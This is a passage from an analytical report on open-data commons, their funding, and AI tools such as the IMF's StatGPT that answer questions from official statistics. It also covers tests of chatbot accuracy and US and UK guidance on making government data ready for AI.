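The Lab has gathered examples in a repository, which held 60 cases from more than 20 countries by August 2025, according to The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its staff searched in English for six months and invited readers to suggest others. The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) reports that almost 40% of the cases aim to support AI development worldwide, and 21 serve countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. About a third deal with culture, language and the preservation of knowledge. Most include text, and technical communities created 13 of the 60 specifically to improve AI.

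Some of the projects began in the 2000s or early 2010s and adopted AI later. The repository therefore shows that shared data can be useful for AI, but it is weak evidence that AI has caused a boom in new commons.

The analysis gives no totals for who governs or funds the 60. The Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons* covers ten, which the Lab chose to show a range of funding models.

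| Commons | Who runs it | Who pays | How people get the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Us (US health data) | National Institutes of Health | US government, $1.5 billion over ten years | Tiered access on a cloud platform |
| AIDA Data Hub (Swedish medical research) | A centre at Linköping University | Members, who can also buy extra services | Members only |
| India AI Platform | Electronics and IT ministry, with Digital India | Indian government | Datasets on external sites |
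| GainForest.Earth (biodiversity) | A non-profit | Donors and foundations | Its own application |
| INSIGHT (UK eye images) | Moorfields Eye Hospital and partners | Public funds, plus charges that depend on the use | Secure research system |
| MIDRC (US medical images) | University of Chicago and three professional bodies | A federal research institute and a Chan Zuckerberg Initiative grant | Free-standing portal, with an account |
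| MLCommons (machine learning) | A membership organisation | Members; academics and small start-ups pay nothing | Mostly by download |
| Common Voice (speech) | Mozilla Foundation | Grants and donations | External platform |
| OpenStreetMap | Volunteers, with a supporting foundation | Donations, membership fees and a conference | Open database |
| POSMO (Swiss travel data) | A cooperative | Seed funding and members' shares | Its own app |

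The Lab sorts these into government-led, philanthropic and membership models. It counts AIDA as government-led, although the funding it lists for AIDA is a membership scheme. INSIGHT, which charges researchers according to how they will use the images, is in none of the three groups, though an agency with no grant might well want to know how charging works.

The examples also don't all clearly fit the definition of a commons. POSMO's contributors own shares in it, and members of the OpenStreetMap Foundation help set its direction. But in describing the India AI Platform, the Lab mentions no role for suppliers or users in governing it, and makes it sound more like an ordinary government data portal.

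Officials can use a collection like this to find ideas and people to call, but not to learn how common data commons are, which kind lasts longest or what proportion fail, since a project that collapsed and took its website down would be hard to find. The Lab says it worked from public websites and did not judge whether any of the funding models were effective or sustainable. The Lab praises All of Us, the case that looks strongest, for its ten years of guaranteed funding, but that period began in 2016 and so ends around 2026.

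### From a prize to an incubator

The Lab also tried to start new commons with a prize. The GovLab's *Signals of Demand* (2025) reports 173 submissions to the New Commons Challenge, which asked for ideas on humanitarian response and local decision-making. The Lab awarded $100,000 each to the CERTI Amazônia Institute and to the Peace Research and Education Program at New York University, the Lab's own university (Open Data Policy Lab, 2025).

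Many of the other entries were promising but not ready for funding, and many concerned Indigenous languages and culture. This led The GovLab, Microsoft and UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, to open the New Commons Incubator to applications in June 2026. According to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, five or six teams will get an in-person meeting and six months of workshops and mentoring. The teams will finish with proposals to show funders, and the organisers say that creating the commons is not the goal.

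The launch post requires applications to be Indigenous-led, but the application form for the New Commons Incubator also admits people who work closely with an Indigenous community and can prove the community's support. Every applicant needs a letter from an institution, which could be a hurdle for a group of speakers with no formal organisation. After applications closed, The GovLab presented the applicants in an August post as evidence of "a global demand". The applications show that people want free training and introductions to funders, but not whether they will keep a commons going for years.

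The Incubator also shows how much the advice has changed since 2021. Chantal Kamgne, a member of its steering committee, said that developers and dataset builders should not alone decide the place of Indigenous languages in AI, and that the people who speak a language should have consent and control over its use. A community with that power can refuse to share its data, which is a reasonable right but very different from publishing data for anyone to use.

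The Lab's definition of a commons has loosened over the same period. In February 2025 it described pooling datasets "across sectors". On 30 June 2026, when it announced a set of frequently asked questions, it wrote that the data could come "from one or more sectors". Under the newer wording, a group of libraries or village schools would qualify without a company or ministry as a partner.

### What could a small agency manage?

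A county office with one data specialist could do a fair amount of this. It could name the specialist as steward, log its decisions, explain each column in plain language, number its revisions and state a standard licence. The first version for a five-column unemployment table would probably take a few days, though someone would have to keep it current.

Making the data easy for AI tools to find takes more skill. Oliver Wise, the former US Commerce Department official, presented three options at the 2025 summit: build a chatbot for the data, describe every variable in a form that machines can interpret, or use the Model Context Protocol to give AI agents instructions for reading the data. A small office should probably start with the descriptions, because they help with any tool and don't require the office to maintain a chatbot. It could also ask a state or national agency to do the technical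 work for many offices at once.

Most small agencies can't take on a data commons unless a larger partner leads it. The $100,000 prizes roughly indicate the cost of developing one, but they don't cover running it for a decade. Young and colleagues warn that technical infrastructure is often expensive and slow to build, and Jütting told the summit that good data "isn't cheap".

The results are harder to judge than the costs. The Lab and The GovLab mostly publish counts of activity: ten city officials in an incubator, 173 entries for a prize, 60 examples in a repository and more than 180 alumni of stewardship training by the end of 2025. These figures show that people are interested, but not that anyone's data became more useful. Young and colleagues told agencies to choose a clear, measurable outcome before starting a project, and the Lab could do the same for its own advice. For example,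 it could ask an AI system the same fifty questions about a dataset before and after an agency improves its metadata, and count the correct answers each time.

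## Do AI tools built on official data work, and have governments taken up the idea?

General chatbots have done badly when people ask them for official statistics. Tools that fetch the figures from a database avoid the main cause of these errors, but few of their makers have reported how often the tools still make mistakes. The best known is StatGPT, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) develops with EPAM, a software company. The Lab's 2024 report used it as an example.

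### How StatGPT works

A language model on its own builds an answer from likely pieces of text, so it can produce a growth rate of 1.3% or 1.1% with equal fluency. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) explained that StatGPT instead uses the model to write a query, an instruction that a database can carry out, and the database supplies the number.

Suppose someone asks how bad unemployment was in Alder County in March. A system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

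1. The model identifies the labour office's unemployment table as the right dataset.
2. It picks the measure (the rate, not the number of people), the code for the county and the month.
3. The software sends this query to the office's API, an interface through which one program requests data from another.
4. The database returns 4.1, and the user sees that figure.

The second step is the hard one. Tebrake's slides show that a request for "economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 countries could lead to 20 sources and about a dozen measures, including several versions of consumer prices. StatGPT therefore divides the work among several agents, including one that writes queries and one that handles dataset availability.

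The slides promise "no hallucinations", and the IMF's later paper, *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), promises the exact published figure "every time". That is a fair description of the number itself, but the model can still query the database for the wrong one. If a user wanted the number of unemployed people and the query fetched the unemployment rate, the figure would be official but the answer would be wrong. This kind of mistake may also be harder to notice because the figure comes from a respectable source.

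### The IMF's test of ordinary chatbots

The IMF team also tested what happens without a tool like StatGPT. They asked ChatGPT and other AI tools for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main forecasting publication. They entered the same prompt 25 times. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT The Dangers of Asking AI About Statistics* (2026) gives the results for ChatGPT:

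| How the team entered the prompt | Runs | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

A full table has 56 growth rates, for seven countries over eight years. The percentages are presumably shares of individual figures. They can't be shares of perfect tables, because ten runs would give a multiple of 10%.

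The last row is the most surprising, since the model did no better even with the right document loaded. The five runs suggest that giving a model a long publication written for people is a poor substitute for retrieving the right row of a table, which matters for any agency planning to build a chatbot on its PDFs. They are too few to show that loading the document made the results worse.

This was a small test with one prompt on one subject, so it is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do, especially those that can query a database themselves. The test also didn't include StatGPT. EPAM's announcement of StatGPT's second version, *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility* (BigDataWire, 2024), reports that more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated it on eight public datasets. It mentions "positive feedback" but gives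 no error rate. The obvious comparison would be to give StatGPT the same 25 prompts.

Other tests have had similar results. A British group of data specialists asked several chatbots and search tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, about the UK's gross domestic product in 1973. They chose a year from before the internet because few websites would have the answer. Most of the models failed, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*.

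*AI and Survey Research* (2026) describes a broader test of 35 tasks based on records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Models that had to reason without the data often made errors large enough to change a decision. Models did far better when they could run code. Accuracy on the descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92%, depending on the model.

Tebrake's "biggest fear" is that people will use ordinary chatbots anyway, because they are easy to use and the results look plausible. In one of his examples, a chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1, which falls between the IMF's published figures of 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The Market Research Society's report on the British test, *Inaccuracies of Generative AI Based Tools for Extracting Data*, also predicts that users will start ignoring the warnings that come with the answers, and it questions the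 point of these services if people have to check everything.

### Is usability now the main obstacle?

Verhulst and his colleague Adam Zable took the IMF paper as support for the fourth wave. In Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, they argue that the challenge with official data is "no longer one of availability, but of (re)usability". People have to search scattered websites, learn each agency's terms and work out which series they need. They think AI should be an "interface layer" that finds authoritative figures, and should not produce its own.

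Verhulst and Zable are right about the IMF's case, where the growth figures were already public and the chatbots still got most of them wrong. They also explain well why metadata matters so much here. If an agency doesn't define its measures clearly, an AI system may treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to reach.

The general claim that usability is the main problem is hard to reconcile with the data winter that Verhulst himself has warned about. It may well be true for the IMF or a rich country's statistical office, but it can't be true for data that nobody has published or that a ministry has just taken down.

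The two problems also overlap. StatGPT needs agencies to provide APIs, so it may be unable to use a table that people can read on a web page. Tebrake and colleagues therefore ask for open APIs, fuller metadata and stronger data governance. For the longer term, they propose a "Global Trusted Data Commons", a comprehensive index of official statistics. This is closer to a library catalogue than to the Lab's jointly governed commons.

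Until then, they suggest that users narrow their requests in stages, first to a subject, then to a dataset and then to the figures. This may help a patient economist, but it requires much of the expertise that a conversational interface was meant to make unnecessary.

### What happened to the early tools

The 2024 report's other examples included the Belgian start-up Wobby, Census GPT, and Parla, the prototype that searches Berlin's city documents. Wobby is the most useful example because its chief executive, Amra Dorjbayar, has been frank about what went wrong.

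Dorjbayar told the Lab's seminar "Making Open Data Conversational" in May 2025 that Wobby had set out to connect "all the data in the world" and make it AI-ready. By the end of 2024 it had "hit a wall". Wobby had given the tool to journalists and other users, and found that people without expertise asked very general questions. To answer them, the system needed information on what every column and category meant, and on what the data could not show. The GovLab quotes Dorjbayar as saying that even with good data and "amazing metadata", the system "does not reach 100% accuracy reliably".

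Wobby then changed direction and added guardrails that limit the questions people can ask. This fits what Dorjbayar had told the Lab for its 2024 report, that tools limited to particular datasets are more accurate. But it falls short of the Lab's hope that anyone could question public data in ordinary language, because the shopkeeper who wants to know whether business is picking up locally is asking the kind of broad question that caused Wobby trouble.

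Census GPT and Wobby dealt with figures, whereas Parla deals with documents, so their answers need different checks. A reader can compare a summary of a Berlin council paper with the paper itself. To check a calculated figure, the reader needs a link to the dataset and also needs to see which rows the system used and what it did with them.

USAFacts, which publishes American government data for the general public, introduced AI more gradually. Kari D'Elia, its head of product, told the same seminar that it had started with an ordinary website and search bar. It later used generative AI to write an analysis of education funding for each of 19,000 school districts, and only then began work on letting readers ask their own questions. Much of her team was cleaning data so that AI systems could use it reliably. USAFacts grew out of the philanthropy of Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of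 Microsoft, and few local governments could afford as much preparation.

### Tracing answers to their source

In 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation worked with Brazil's comptroller general and Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, on AI tools that answer questions from government data. To make errors easier to catch, the tools link each answer to the records behind it. They connect to the data through the Model Context Protocol.

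OKFN's *New Field Guide* (2026) introduces the results, including a six-step framework for recording provenance. The Foundation advises developers to separate facts from interpretation and to check the arithmetic. For example, if the labour office's tool reports that unemployment in Alder County rose by 0.3 percentage points, it should show the two monthly rates and the subtraction, and present any explanation of the rise separately.

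The Foundation also acknowledges a "blank chat" problem, presumably that people facing an empty box don't know what they can ask. At the closing event, audience members suggested adding sample questions to data catalogues. An agency could do this cheaply, and the questions would help both the AI system and the user.

The government partners liked the pilot. Thaimai (2026), in *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data*, quotes Otávio Neves of the Brazilian comptroller's office on the "enormous value" of explaining parliamentary amendments in plain language. Gustavo Suarez of AGESIC saw the next challenge as the running costs, which depend on how much text the models process. His team was also testing several models so it could adapt the tool to other important datasets.

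These comments show that two governments found the approach promising, but Thaimai's account of the event gives no error rates. Traceability lets a careful user find out that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers, and as the Lab warned in 2024, many people won't follow the link.

### What the Lab's observatory counts

The Lab keeps an online "observatory" of cases that combine open data with generative AI. The GovLab's *The Intersections of Open Data and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the observatory had passed 100 examples by April 2025, with 19 recent additions. The additions included Ask ReliefWeb, which helps humanitarian workers find information in a library of reports, and InkubaLM, a language model for African languages such as Swahili and Hausa.

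Many people are experimenting, judging by the total, but the examples are too different to form one trend. Of the 19 additions, eight are language models, two are datasets for training models and nine are tools. Only two of the tools, Inlook.AI and USAFacts, are mainly for exploring official statistics or other government figures. Another, Scholastic AI, answers questions from files that users upload, and one is a chatbot for the oil and gas industry. Not all the additions are new. The language model BLOOM came out in 2022, before ChatGPT.

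According to a footnote, the observatory "does not assess the effectiveness or practices" of its examples, so it can't show whether Ask ReliefWeb saves aid workers time or gives them correct answers. To find out, the Lab would need figures on regular users, errors and decisions that the tools improved, even if only for ten of the hundred cases.

### American and British guidance

Governments have taken up the idea of AI-ready data more clearly than the idea of a fourth wave. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau and publishes more than 150,000 open datasets, released guidance on AI-ready data on 16 January 2025. (Its web page misprints the year as 2024.) The department wanted chatbots to answer questions such as the population of Suitland, Maryland, accurately and to use its figures over less reliable ones.

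Oliver Wise, then its chief data officer, wrote that data now had to be "machine-understandable" and not just machine-readable. A computer can read a column headed "rate" without any information about what the rate measures. The department therefore recommends a description of every variable, a permanent identifier for each dataset and a record of changes between versions. It also recommends that publishers mark unknown metadata as unknown instead of omitting the field, and that they consider stating when the next update is due.

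The department advises against AI systems giving statistics straight from their training data, and recommends retrieval and fine-tuning instead. Retrieval is better for current figures. The department wrote this guidance for its own bureaus and hoped others would use it, but no one is required to follow it.

The UK government published *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* a year later, on 19 January 2026. The guidelines' four "pillars" are based on a framework from the Open Data Institute (ODI), the British organisation that helped run the Lab's Summer of Open Data.

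| | US Commerce Department | UK government | ODI framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical form | APIs, direct downloads, websites that crawlers can read | APIs, modern file formats, data at several levels of detail | Structure that suits machine learning and AI tools |
| Quality | Descriptions of each variable, version control, accuracy checks | Quality plan, rich metadata, a named owner | Accurate, complete, consistent and maintained |
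| Law | Licences and usage policies that machines can read | A lawful basis, privacy assessments, access controls | Compliance with all relevant laws |
| Responsibility | No separate treatment of ethics | Staff roles and skills, notes on bias and acceptable use | Ethical and secure management throughout the data's life |

The American and British guidance differ most in the kind of data they cover. The American guidance is about open data, while the British guidance also covers welfare and health records that the public will never be able to download, which is why so much of it deals with privacy and access. In one of its examples, officials needed more than a year to align privacy notices across departments before they could use AI to analyse public consultations.

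The British guidance also raises a problem for the Lab's idea that open data can improve AI. It says that highly aggregated data is generally unsuitable for training because aggregation removes the detail that models learn from. The individual records behind the aggregated county unemployment table would be better for training, but the labour office can't publish them without exposing people's private lives. The guidance suggests synthetic data as one way to address this.

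### Did the Lab influence these policies?

Wise is the clearest link between the Lab and the American guidance. He spoke at the Lab's first panel on the fourth wave in May 2023 and at its summit in 2025. In late 2023, a board he chaired set up the working group on AI and open data. The 2023 panel suggested making government data easier for web crawlers to read, and the department later recommended this too.

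These facts show contact and some shared ideas, but not that the Lab caused the policy. The department had other reasons to act, including a law that already required it to publish machine-readable data. Its working group also received 37 public submissions and held workshops with outside experts. The department began asking for those submissions in April 2024, a month before the Lab published its main report.

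The ODI is a more obvious source for the British guidance. The UK government also reviewed work by the World Bank, and the guidance lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Databricks as contributors, but not The GovLab. Microsoft, the Lab's partner, could therefore influence the guidance without going through the Lab.

Others were making the same two-way argument. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* describes a programme in which one half uses AI to improve data and the other prepares data for AI. The Lab was part of a wider discussion among people who often knew one another, and it is difficult to say who persuaded whom.

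### Critics and the Lab's replies

Guests at the Lab's own seminars have made some of the sharpest criticisms of the fourth wave. Anastasija Nikiforova of the University of Tartu, who had warned of "data hoarding", also wanted data quality to come before availability. She said that the quality of data and metadata was often questionable, and that poor results would damage public trust.

The Lab largely agrees with her, and responds by advising officials on documentation and quality. Governments' own accounts suggest that following this advice will take a lot of work. The American department admits that its open data is "largely siloed by bureau", with inconsistent metadata. Britain's National Health Service reported having more than 50 systems for managing contacts with the people it serves and 190 services for authorising access. A new principle or checklist won't fix these problems without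 years of funding.

Renata Ávila of Open Knowledge was more concerned about who would benefit. She thought citizens understood data better than experts assume, and described how people test an AI system by asking about themselves, then their home town, then their own field. But according to The GovLab, she also thought the money and programmes for citizens' projects had gone, partly because of austerity. Gretchen Deo of Microsoft was more hopeful at the same seminar, saying that people without data science skills could now query data directly. The Lab has responded with prizes, incubators and training, which help a small number of teams. The pilots in Brazil and Uruguay show that even national governments have to consider the cost of running these tools, which a neighbourhood group would find harder to cover.

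Anastasia Stasenko, chief executive of Pleias, raised the objection about extraction at the May 2025 seminar. She complained that other developers profit from good public data "but then they don't contribute back". Pleias trains its models only on openly licensed data. It has contributed to Common Corpus, a collection of more than two trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that includes French and American government material. It had also gathered over 100 million government PDFs.

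The Lab's main answer to this problem is the data commons, whose members could require a company to give something in return. That works for new collections but not for data already open, because an open licence lets a company use the data without sharing its improvements. Closing the data would also go against Stasenko's own wish that "open can stay open".

Public bodies are meanwhile taking on more of the cost. Verhulst and Zable ask whether AI companies or data producers should make sure that people get the right figures, and they read the IMF paper as suggesting that the burden falls increasingly on the producers. A statistical office may therefore pay both to prepare its data and to serve it to AI companies' software, and still be blamed when a chatbot misquotes it. The UK guidance cites Britain's National Archives as saying that AI agents and bots were already causing sudden surges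 in demand. It suggests rate limiting, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given time. This would protect the service while keeping the data open, but it wouldn't make the companies share what they build with the data.
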